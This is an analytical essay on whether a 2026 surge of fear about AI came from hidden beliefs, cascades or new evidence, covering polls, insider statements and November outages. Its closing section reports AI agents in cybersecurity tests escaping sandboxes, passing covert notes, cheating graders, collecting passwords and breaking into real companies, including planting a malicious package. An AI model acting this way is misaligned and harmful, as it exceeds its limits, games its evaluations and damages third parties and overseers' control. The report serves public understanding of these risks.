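Quinnipiac asked the same question shortly before and shortly after Coxon's post, so we can check whether opinion jumped along with attention. The question was whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in the September poll. Opinion clearly worsened before the most widely seen warning about AI, but there is no sign that it worsened further afterwards.

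This question is a poor test of fear of extinction, because people can think AI may end humanity and still find it useful. In the Yahoo poll of October 2025, more than half of Americans thought AI would probably destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Coxon's post could therefore have changed many people's minds about extinction without changing what they said about AI in daily life.

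Some opinions do seem to have changed. YouGov's title for its poll of 18–21 September describes concerns as "rising quickly", and the 61% among liberals is well above any earlier figure for the whole population. If the poll of liberals came after 8 September, some of that increase could date from the days of the surge. It could also have built up over the summer, when the employees' letter was in the news.

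Changes in opinion and in attention are not directly comparable, because a share that starts at 45% can only slightly more than double, while view counts can multiply a hundredfold. Still, on the repeated questions about extinction and about whether AI does more harm than good, the worried share of all adults never rose by more than 11 points in a year. The share who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose faster, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, but that rise also came before Coxon's post. Most people who saw the post probably either agreed with it already or were not persuaded by it.

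Less is known about what happened after news coverage faded. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, released a poll on 8 October, a month after the post. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten wanted it kept under human control. The Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that these worries crossed party lines and that few people had much confidence in either party to manage AI. Unease was evidently still common, but Quinnipiac had found 80% of Americans concerned about AI in March, so the answers might have been much the same if Coxon had never posted.

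## The case that hidden belief came into the open

Coxon's post drew enormous attention but seems to have changed relatively few minds. One explanation is that many people already feared AI and had kept it to themselves. The blogger paddo gives this explanation in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) and calls the process a "preference cascade", a term borrowed from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In a preference cascade, people reveal a hidden opinion once they see others do so, which is how Kuran explained sudden revolutions.

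The argument is strongest for people who work at AI companies:

1. Before September 2026, many of them already believed that AI might kill everyone.
2. Saying so in public could cost them money, their jobs or their standing, so they kept quiet or softened it.
3. Coxon's resignation, which a senior colleague endorsed within hours, made it less costly to speak.
4. Others then said what they had believed for some time.

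If all four steps are right, the alarm that insiders voiced in September was sincere, and they had felt it for longer than it seemed. The public would have learned what the people building AI think, but not necessarily about any new danger.

### What insiders said about each other

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. He told the BBC that staff still at the companies were frightened, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

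Outsiders cannot check one man's account of private conversations, but several people who could have contradicted it supported it. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces many of their posts. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to get one. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

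Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Marks and a colleague, Joe Benton, also called Coxon's account broadly accurate. These statements are more useful here than a risk estimate alone because they describe colleagues' views as well as the speakers' own.

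Hubinger replied to Coxon's message 83 minutes after it was posted. People rarely form a view on human extinction that quickly, so he almost certainly held his already. Most of the others posted later that day or the next, so they had more time to be influenced.

But fear was not equally common at every company. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, so his account of hidden fear fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of development terrifying but said he didn't know how likely literal extinction was.

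Some insiders also described new worries. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote hours before Coxon resigned that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. If Clark meant what he wrote, he had not been hiding this worry, and he was not reacting to Coxon.

Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at a US government centre, said he now saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano had earlier given a 50% chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level, according to Alexander (2026) in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, so he had not been hiding a fear of AI. The change seems to be in how soon he expected the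 danger.

### What it can cost to speak

Employees of AI companies often receive part of their pay as equity, which they lose if they leave too early. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and needed six to keep any of his, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. He still owned equity in OpenAI, however.

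Coxon's loss of his shares is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that speaking is costly, because he lost them by resigning and would have lost them even if he had said nothing.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Alexander says the refusal could have cost Kokotajlo $2 million in equity. OpenAI dropped such clauses from its standard exit papers after reporters exposed them that year, so this deterrent had weakened well before Coxon's post.

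Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, which suggests that a famous scientist can feel constrained too. An employee may hold back simply to avoid embarrassing an employer, so he could have felt this way without any threat from Google.

The staff who backed Coxon also had money at stake, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, who chaired the president's council of science advisers, called for a pause in the sale while someone investigated Coxon's claims, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, wrote that he would gladly give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival.

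People may also keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction, wrote in the statement's introduction that voicing concerns about the most severe risks can be difficult (Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*). It offered the sentence as a way around this. Signing alongside hundreds of other people is less embarrassing than making the same claim alone.

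Some evidence suggests that speaking out carried little penalty by 2026. Hubinger, Marks and Wang all worked at Anthropic when they posted. By September, roughly 1,400 employees of leading companies had signed the July letter asking for ways to slow AI development. But several of those who spoke in September said they were writing in a personal capacity, so they still felt some need for caution.

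The risk of speaking out probably depends on what an employee wants to say. Anthropic's chief executive had talked about catastrophe for years, so an employee who said that AI might kill everyone was unlikely to shock anyone there. It is riskier to say that one's own employer is behaving irresponsibly or has no adequate plan. Coxon made the first criticism and Hubinger made the second, and both were more awkward for the company than a general warning about AI.

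These cases mostly involve people who eventually spoke. There is no public record of people who stayed silent because of the consequences of speaking, so the known cases can't show how many of them there were.

### What researchers said in confidence

Confidential surveys give better evidence of private belief. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues have surveyed AI researchers several times. Nolan gives results from 2022, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a question and its results from 2023, and Alexander describes the 2024 survey. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* adds answers that a panel of AI experts gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026, three months before Coxon's post.

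| Year | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Machine-learning researchers | Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or something similarly severe | Median 5% |
| 2022 | The same group | Chance of such an outcome because people lose control of advanced AI | Median 10% |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers, from a survey of 2,778 | Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
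| 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Over half said at least 10% |
| 2026 | AI experts | Chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, if AI progress by 2030 is rapid | Median 10% |
| 2026 | The same experts | The same, if progress is slow | Median 2% |

AI researchers were therefore privately taking the possibility seriously by 2022, before the first open letter. The mean answer in 2023 was about three times the median, so a minority must have been far more worried than the typical researcher.

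Private worry may also have grown. If over half of researchers said at least 10% in 2024, the median had reached 10%, twice the 2023 figure. But Grace and colleagues worded the question in several ways, and in 2022 a change of wording alone moved the median from 5% to 10%, so it isn't clear how much of the apparent rise is real.

A larger weakness of the surveys for this argument is that most respondents in 2024 were academics who didn't work for AI companies. The closest thing to a confidential survey of insiders is 25 interviews with leading researchers at AI companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Coxon stressed the same danger a year later.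 The sample is small, though, and the interviews were about that subject, so the researchers already had it in mind.

The most outspoken insiders were far more worried than the typical expert on the 2026 panel. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gave a more than 10% chance that it would kill everyone within ten years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites even higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind (about 50%), and Marcus Williams of OpenAI (70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown). September's posts may therefore have revealed what a more worried group inside the companies had been thinking, but they did not reveal the views of AI experts in general.

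The panel does show a gap between experts and the public about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, while members of the public gave 35%. Experts had evidently not passed on all of their concern, either because they had kept it quiet or because few people were listening.

If researchers generally hide their fear, their confidential estimates should be higher than their public ones. In the available figures, they are lower. The median confidential answer in 2023 was 5%, while *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes public estimates of 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 25% from Amodei, each for some kind of catastrophe. This comparison is biased against the claim that researchers hide their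 fear, because worried people are more likely to volunteer an estimate. A proper test would compare the same employees' answers in private and in public, as Bursztyn and colleagues did with donations in Pittsburgh.

The newest survey came too late for that test. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. By then they had lived through two months of public alarm, so their answers are a poor guide to what they thought before it.

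### Concealed, ignored or not yet common knowledge

The best-known insiders had hardly hidden their views. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement in 2023. Altman had called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei was discussing the danger by October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, in a debate that Alexander links to. Hinton put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10% to 50% in 2023, and in September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate, so his public estimate had not become more alarming.

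Insiders had already made their belief public, but most people had ignored it. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which smouldered within a small community and went out. By September, Lambert argued, events such as the attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had dried the ground. On this account, the surge happened mostly because the audience had become readier to listen, and much less because of any new courage among insiders.

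Ignored and concealed beliefs leave different records, even though they can look the same to someone hearing of them for the first time. An ignored belief will appear in old interviews and signatures. If people concealed a belief, there should be private evidence, such as confidential answers or messages to friends, in which they expressed more alarm than they did publicly at the time.

Some of what insiders believed does seem to have been hard for outsiders to discover. A signature under a sentence about priorities doesn't show whether the signer thinks the risk is 1% or 30%. Many people dismiss chief executives' statements as marketing, and those statements reveal little about what employees think. Wang's remark about her peers and Marks's about senior staff supplied some of the missing information. Paddo thought this was why the post spread so far, since a resignation is harder to dismiss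 when colleagues still at the company back it up.

Even a belief that people neither hide nor ignore can also have little effect if they are unsure whether others share it. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose 50 researchers at a company are all worried, and each would ask management to slow down if at least 40 colleagues would do the same. Each knows that a few friends are worried but can only guess about the rest, so nobody asks. A private email telling each of them that all 50 are worried would help, but a cautious researcher might wonder whether the others had read it. They would have much less doubt if they all discussed the same famous post and saw each other doing so.

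Openly sharing these worries could matter a great deal for AI, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff kept racing because they believed no one else would act responsibly. If the staff learned that people at rival companies were just as worried, they might think a joint slowdown more realistic, even if they learned nothing new about the technology.

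Within a week of the post, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. That fits the idea that hidden belief came into the open, but Amodei had hoped since at least 2017 that AI companies would cooperate on safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also supported slowing down in a blog post two days before Coxon resigned. Leading figures were therefore already moving towards coordination, and Coxon's post may have sped this up rather than caused it.

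The term "hidden belief" fits the employees of these companies better than their heads, whose beliefs were not hidden. The public learned from the employees' posts how widespread the fear was, how soon they expected disaster, and how little confidence some of them had in their employers' plans.

### Whether insiders frightened each other

Even a sincere, long-held belief may be mistaken. Staff at AI companies could resemble Kuran and Sunstein's anti-nuclear activist, whose friends all share the activist's fears. AI company employees work together, often socialise together and read the same essays. A new employee who finds that respected colleagues expect a catastrophe has good reason to take the idea seriously, and the next new employee meets one more worried colleague. This would be a local cascade, in which a thousand worried employees might be relying on the judgment of a few.

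The computer scientist Newport offered a similar explanation in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He guessed that the companies pursue their riskiest systems because of an ideology, common in Silicon Valley, that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. He added that he, like many computer scientists with no formal ties to Silicon Valley, does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. Field and colleagues' interviews give this some support, since the academics they interviewed were more sceptical than company researchers that AI could set off explosive growth by improving itself.

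Selection could produce the same uniformity without persuasion. A company whose founders fear superintelligence will attract applicants who fear it too. Before a public event at Harvard on the existential risk from AI, attendees' median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The questions were worded slightly differently and asked more than two years apart, but most of a gap that large probably comes from who chose to attend. If Anthropic's staff joined because they were worried, each may have reached that view independently, but their agreement is weak evidence of what other well-informed people would conclude.

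Insiders can reply that they know things outsiders don't. These researchers train and test the systems they fear, including some the public has never used, whereas Kuran and Sunstein's activists did not run reactors. If nuclear engineers had been warning about reactors, their neighbours would have had good reason to listen. Coxon told Axios that models' awareness of being tested, once science fiction, was now a daily part of working with them. Marks cited models from several developers that had broken out of secure test environments and into real companies without being asked to.

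A researcher who doubts a colleague's fears can often test them with an experiment, whereas a resident of Love Canal had no way to measure what was in the ground.

This reply is convincing about the present, because insiders are well placed to judge whether current models are hard to monitor and whether they sometimes ignore restrictions. But the risk of extinction also depends on things no one has observed, such as how quickly AI could improve itself and whether people would notice and stop it in time. Insiders have to judge these partly by arguments that outsiders can assess just as well. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously, said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill everyone. Because insiders' views on extinction rest partly on argument rather than observation, Marks's remark about senior staff is ambiguous. They may be more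 worried because they have seen more evidence, or because they have spent longer among worried people.

Alexander argued that researchers outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside. The 2024 survey shows that many academics shared the basic fear, so it isn't limited to the companies. But Alexander's claim goes too far, because Hubinger's estimate was well above the typical expert's on the 2026 panel. Experts also disagree. Hinton and Bengio are very worried, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them and now runs an AI company, says he is not.

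The extra alarm inside the companies could come from better evidence, from the kind of people who work there, or from colleagues frightening each other, and counting worried employees won't distinguish between these causes. The companies could publish more of the test results that worry their staff, so that outsiders could judge the evidence.

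## The case that concern fed on itself

Jan Leike, Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon all warned of danger as they left AI companies, but Coxon's post drew far more attention than the other two. Hidden fear inside the companies doesn't fully explain this, because the public had heard insiders' fears before. Perhaps the public reaction was a cascade. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Hardly anyone can check whether AI might kill everyone, so people judge by what they hear from others.
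2. Near-identical warnings drew very different amounts of attention, so something other than their content must have decided which one spread.
3. Coxon's warning spread because people repeated and endorsed it, and each repetition made the danger seem more believable to others.
4. The size of the reaction is therefore a poor guide to the size of the danger.

Lichtenberg made most of this argument in Fortune two days after Coxon's post. On this account, trivial things such as the timing of an algorithm, or which accounts share a post first, can make one message spread while an identical one goes nowhere. Lichtenberg argued only that the post's huge reach didn't make its claim more credible than Sharma's or Geoffrey Hinton's, and did not conclude that Coxon was wrong. Lichtenberg added that a cascade can make people seem to agree more than they do, which fits the modest movement in the polls.

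In *Availability Cascades*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls Kuran and Sunstein's article the most important paper he has come across in twenty years. He argues that people get worked up about whatever happens to be in front of them when a cascade starts. Many important topics never set off a cascade and many unimportant ones do, so in his view a cascade's existence and size don't show whether its topic matters.

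Andreessen's post never mentions AI, but he had called fear of AI a moral panic in 2023, and his firm has invested heavily in AI companies. The post also describes a start-up's founder as an availability entrepreneur, whose job is to set off a cascade of interest in the company. If he is right, there is reason to distrust enthusiasm about AI too, because it could have spread the same way as fear of AI, and investors may have been copying each other.

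The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank that often argues against new technology rules, went further. In its account of "tech panics", the public at first understands a new technology so poorly that it accepts claims about its destructive power. Fear then spreads quickly among alarmists and people policymakers listen to. The think tank also wrote that emotional rhetoric about new technology's effects, such as those on jobs, "inevitably proves false". The theory of cascades does not support that claim, and anyone who accepted it would dismiss a true warning along with the false ones.

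### What follows if it was a cascade

Attention to Coxon's warning was almost certainly self-reinforcing, because a post can reach 110 million views only if people keep sharing it and ranking software keeps showing it to more users. It is less clear that belief spread the same way. Millions of people read Coxon's own words, and each could have decided whether they were convincing without caring how many others had read them.

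A stranger who shares Coxon's post adds no evidence about AI, but a researcher who tests AI models and says that Coxon is right may add some. The post attracted both kinds of support, and a count of views or shares doesn't distinguish between them.

The second step of the argument assumes that the same words deserve the same response whenever someone says them. Suppose a resident says in February that the town's water tastes odd, and nobody reacts. Another resident says the same in September, after several families on the street have fallen ill, and the whole town is alarmed. By then the town had more evidence. Something similar may have happened with AI. In the months between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, news outlets reported that AI models had escaped from test environments.

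However, an audience can become more receptive without being better informed. Lichtenberg thought the backlash against data centres had prepared people for Coxon's message. Someone angry about electricity prices may find it easier to believe that AI companies are reckless, but electricity prices are not evidence that AI will kill everyone. It would help to know how many people who shared the post had already heard about the escaped models.

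Suppose someone thinks a warning has a 5% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 19. If true warnings are twice as likely as false ones to cause a huge public reaction, seeing such a reaction should raise the odds to 2 to 19, or about 10%. If true and false warnings are equally likely to cause one, the estimate should stay at 5%. Andreessen's position amounts to saying that they are equally likely, but he gives no figures, and they would be very hard to collect.

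By the same reasoning, learning that a reaction was a cascade should not by itself lower anyone's estimate below 5%. That would make sense only if false warnings were more likely than true ones to set off cascades. A critic who thinks the danger is small needs reasons based on AI itself.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues offered such reasons in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in 2023. They argued that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, and so has reason to keep them alive. Machines would have to run the mines, factories and power stations before AI could do without humans, and each step towards that would give people a chance to intervene. The argument is weaker if an AI could persuade people to help it. Richards and colleagues considered this possibility and recommended training people to resist manipulation, as companies teach staff to spot fraudulent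 emails.

They also noted that people take cues from each other about what deserves attention. They feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from harms AI was already doing, such as helping governments track people. One of the four was a vice president at Google, but that doesn't affect the merit of their argument about mines and factories.

### Who gains from alarm and who gains from calm

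Other critics think AI companies encouraged the alarm because they benefit from it. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares them with tobacco companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI executives did something new by talking about a much larger future harm instead of casting doubt on the harm their products do now. In Kayser-Bril's view, this made the present harm look small and made the executives seem like the only people able to control the technology.

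The evidence is mostly about timing. In early 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. Executives including Elon Musk then signed the letter calling for a pause, which none of them observed. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction and moments later praised voluntary rules the companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril found no mention of societal collapse in earlier official lists of AI risks, such as a Commission document from 2021.

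Official talk changed fast, but the order of events doesn't show why the executives spoke. They and the politicians could all have been reacting to ChatGPT, a striking new product released in November 2022. Kayser-Bril accepts that a secret plan is unlikely and suggests that executives noticed how well the story worked. But some of them, such as Dario Amodei, had worried about AI long before they had anything to sell.

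The strategy would also have been a risky way to avoid regulation. The AI Act, as the European Union adopted it in 2024, puts extra duties on companies that make the most powerful models, and the alarm of September 2026 led politicians to propose outright bans.

A company might still gain by seeming powerful, since an investor who hears that its product could end civilisation may well conclude that it could also make a lot of money. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Bender thought the warnings diverted attention from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. This theory explains warnings from chief executives better than it explains Coxon's, since Coxon accused the companies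 of recklessness and gave up equity in one of them.

Groups that campaign about extinction have wealthy backers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave several million dollars to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter calling for a pause, received cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network. Such donors don't obviously profit from public fear, but people who work for these groups would find it harder to raise money if everyone decided the risk was negligible. AlgorithmWatch has a similar interest in keeping attention on present harms.

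The side urging calm about AI also has a great deal of money. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) mentions several new Super PACs, political funds that can raise unlimited money, that aim to elect American legislators who are reluctant to regulate AI. Andreessen's firm is a major donor to one of them.

Almost everyone prominent in the debate about AI therefore has something to gain, and a reader who ignored all interested speakers would have few left to listen to. It is more useful to check whether someone said the same thing before they stood to gain from it, or when saying it hurt their own interests. This only tests sincerity, and someone who is paid to make a claim may still be right.

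### Campaigns that did not catch on

If campaigners could create alarm about extinction at will, it should have taken hold well before September 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to demand stricter rules on AI, tried to explain why it hadn't. By late 2025 famous scientists had been warning the public about extinction for nearly three years, but Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, even around the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

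They also tested messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act, and warnings about extinction had the least in every demographic group. In a separate survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. These explanations come from general psychology, so they are less certain than the failure they are meant to explain.

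They advise talking about harms that people can easily picture. Citing the availability heuristic, they recommend vivid stories of present-day harm "regardless of how common they may be". They are evidently sincere, but their advice makes them availability entrepreneurs.

These results are good evidence that campaigners cannot produce alarm at will, but they don't rule out a cascade in 2026. Andreessen himself thinks that most attempts to start one fail. A message test measures how people respond to a researcher's message, whereas in a cascade they respond to neighbours, colleagues and politicians who are already talking about the risk. The threshold model predicts that people who would feel foolish being the first to mention extinction will mention it once enough others have, so a warning could do badly in a test and still spread.

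### Blaming AI for the outages of November 2026

Two months after Coxon's post, many people blamed AI for a series of computer failures. These failures are easier to study than the risk of extinction because engineers could look for their causes.

Microsoft's email and Teams services began to fail at about noon on Thursday 12 November. Within about an hour, users in 74 countries and territories had reported problems, according to *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026). *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a Microsoft executive later told staff that so many customers had never before gone without email for so long.

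On Friday, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the United States from taking off for about five hours, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). It was the second nationwide halt since the attacks of September 2001 (PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026)). Over the following days, several large banks, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had trouble.

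Microsoft denied almost at once that AI was involved. On Friday it blamed a network upgrade and said the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. In a fuller explanation on Monday 16 November, it said that a software change that began rolling out in July contained a bug, which caused a failure only when traffic rose and fewer servers were available. Microsoft's tests had missed the bug because they focused on less powerful machines. Microsoft sells AI and would not want people to blame AI for the outage, but inventing such a detailed explanation would have been risky.

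The government took longer to explain the flight halt:

- On the evening of 13 November, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed old technology that had become overloaded, while Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said there was no sign of a cyberattack (ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026)).
- On 14 November, Duffy blamed a router that had failed during routine maintenance, as Boggs (2026), in *What caused the FAA ground stop?*, reported. That weekend he also accused the contractor, L3Harris, of incompetence.
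- By 18 November, the government was saying that the trouble began when workers replaced old copper wires with fibre-optic cable, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*. A network problem then overwhelmed older equipment.

These accounts are compatible, since new cable, a faulty router and overloaded equipment could all have contributed to one failure. But people who followed the news heard the emphasis change several times in five days and had some reason to wonder whether it would change again.

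Some people already suspected AI. On 10 November, three days before the halt, the FAA had announced that SMART, an AI system that advises air traffic controllers, would go into use nationwide. *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the timing led to widespread speculation. The suspicion was reasonable at first, because a new system is an obvious thing to check when an old network breaks down.

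It gained a powerful supporter on Monday 16 November, when Mullin appeared on Fox News. He said that the government's cybersecurity agency had seen no evidence of an attack and thought the incidents were unrelated. He then repeated a theory from an unnamed person in the technology industry. According to *Megyn Kelly rips Markwayne Mullin over tech outage remark* (Backus, 2026), this person blamed superintelligence because existing programs "aren't designed to work as fast". Mullin compared an AI that repairs its own code to a builder who changes one part of a house and finds that everything else has to change too. He said the explanation made sense to him.

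A viewer who heard this theory from Mullin, a headline and a friend might have thought three separate sources supported it, including a cabinet secretary with access to secret intelligence, but all three were repeating one anonymous person's guess.

There is less sign that people were afraid to disagree. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly said the next day that she had "zero faith" in Mullin, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, asked for some facts first. Duffy also maintained that AI was not to blame for the flight halt. So the theory may have spread through an informational cascade, but doubters could speak freely.

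AI may have played an indirect part in some of the other failures. VandeHei and Allen cite a newspaper report that bank executives and NSA officials told lawmakers about rushed repairs. AI had found weaknesses in old software, and some systems broke as engineers hurried to fix the weaknesses before hackers could get in. VandeHei and Allen wrote that these repairs contributed to some of the outages, while Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, cites the same newspaper as attributing most of the failures to them.

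Hanna and Muldowney, in *Why is Everything Breaking?*, put more blame on companies that had neglected old code and laid off the people who understood it. They thought faulty AI-written code could also have caused some failures, but private companies would be unlikely to admit it. The claim that AI caused the outages therefore seems false for the flight halt and Microsoft, but may be partly true for some others.

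Mathis also reports that the outages set off a "panic-buying spree". Without sales figures, it is hard to tell how large it was, or whether shoppers were reacting to the outages or to each other. Some may have been following advice like that of VandeHei and Allen, who urged readers not to panic but also told them to keep more cash at home and buy basic emergency supplies. This is sensible for one household, but if many do it in the same week, shops may run short, and the empty shelves could frighten people who had ignored the news.

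On 17 November, before the government had settled on the fibre-optic cable as the cause, Greenwood (2026) predicted in *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop* that huge numbers of people would go on blaming AI whatever new evidence came out. Greenwood held the industry responsible because it had spent years telling people that AI was immensely powerful and dangerous. This is plausible, but Greenwood had no survey to support it.

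The polls that followed don't settle whether people believed the correction. Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* describes a survey of 1,050 likely voters on 18, 19 and 22 November, in which 46% thought the recent problems were part of a coordinated cyberattack, 28% called them a coincidence and 26% were not sure. Officials had been saying for days that they saw no sign of an attack, so many voters either had not heard this or did not believe it. But blaming a cyberattack is different from blaming an AI system that went wrong. The reported answers also left no obvious choice for people who thought rushed repairs had caused several of the failures, since that would be neither an attack nor a coincidence.

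In another poll, on 20–23 November, two thirds of Americans thought major outages had been more frequent than usual, and 65% were at least somewhat worried about major cyberattacks (YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026)). They may well have been right about the outages. But Edelman found no detectable rise between June and September in the share of adults who had experienced a cyber incident (*US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*). That survey came before the November failures, though, and might not pick up attacks on banks or airports.

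As with TWA 800, many people seem to have blamed the failure on a danger they already feared. Their mistake about the cause did not show that the danger was imaginary. To find out whether the correction worked, a pollster would have had to ask the same people, before and after the government blamed the cable, whether AI had stopped the flights.

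## Three explanations and how to tell them apart

A third explanation is that people became more worried because the evidence changed. In 2026, AI models from several companies broke into real computer systems during tests, and OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models. Under the other two explanations, people can reveal beliefs they had hidden, or a cascade can spread, without anyone learning anything new about AI.

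### What AI models did during tests

The biggest incident began while OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran many copies of each model, called agents, in sandboxes, which are test environments meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began leaving each other notes in a shared software store in May and found a way to reach the internet through it. In July they entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported that thousands of agents got out of their sandboxes and hundreds joined the attack.

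The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes were among those 198. Most agents had already got the correct answer by cheating, but some had read that the grader would also check their method. OpenAI's grader didn't check the method, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't raise their scores. Some agents had drifted away from their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access for the group.

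On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its Claude models (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It added a fourth in a longer assessment in September. In each test, Anthropic had told Claude to break into a fictional target and said Claude had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it online. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database.

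Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic then reran the model from various points in the transcript, changing the evidence each time. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

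Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised its target was real, but it kept going in most of Anthropic's reruns.

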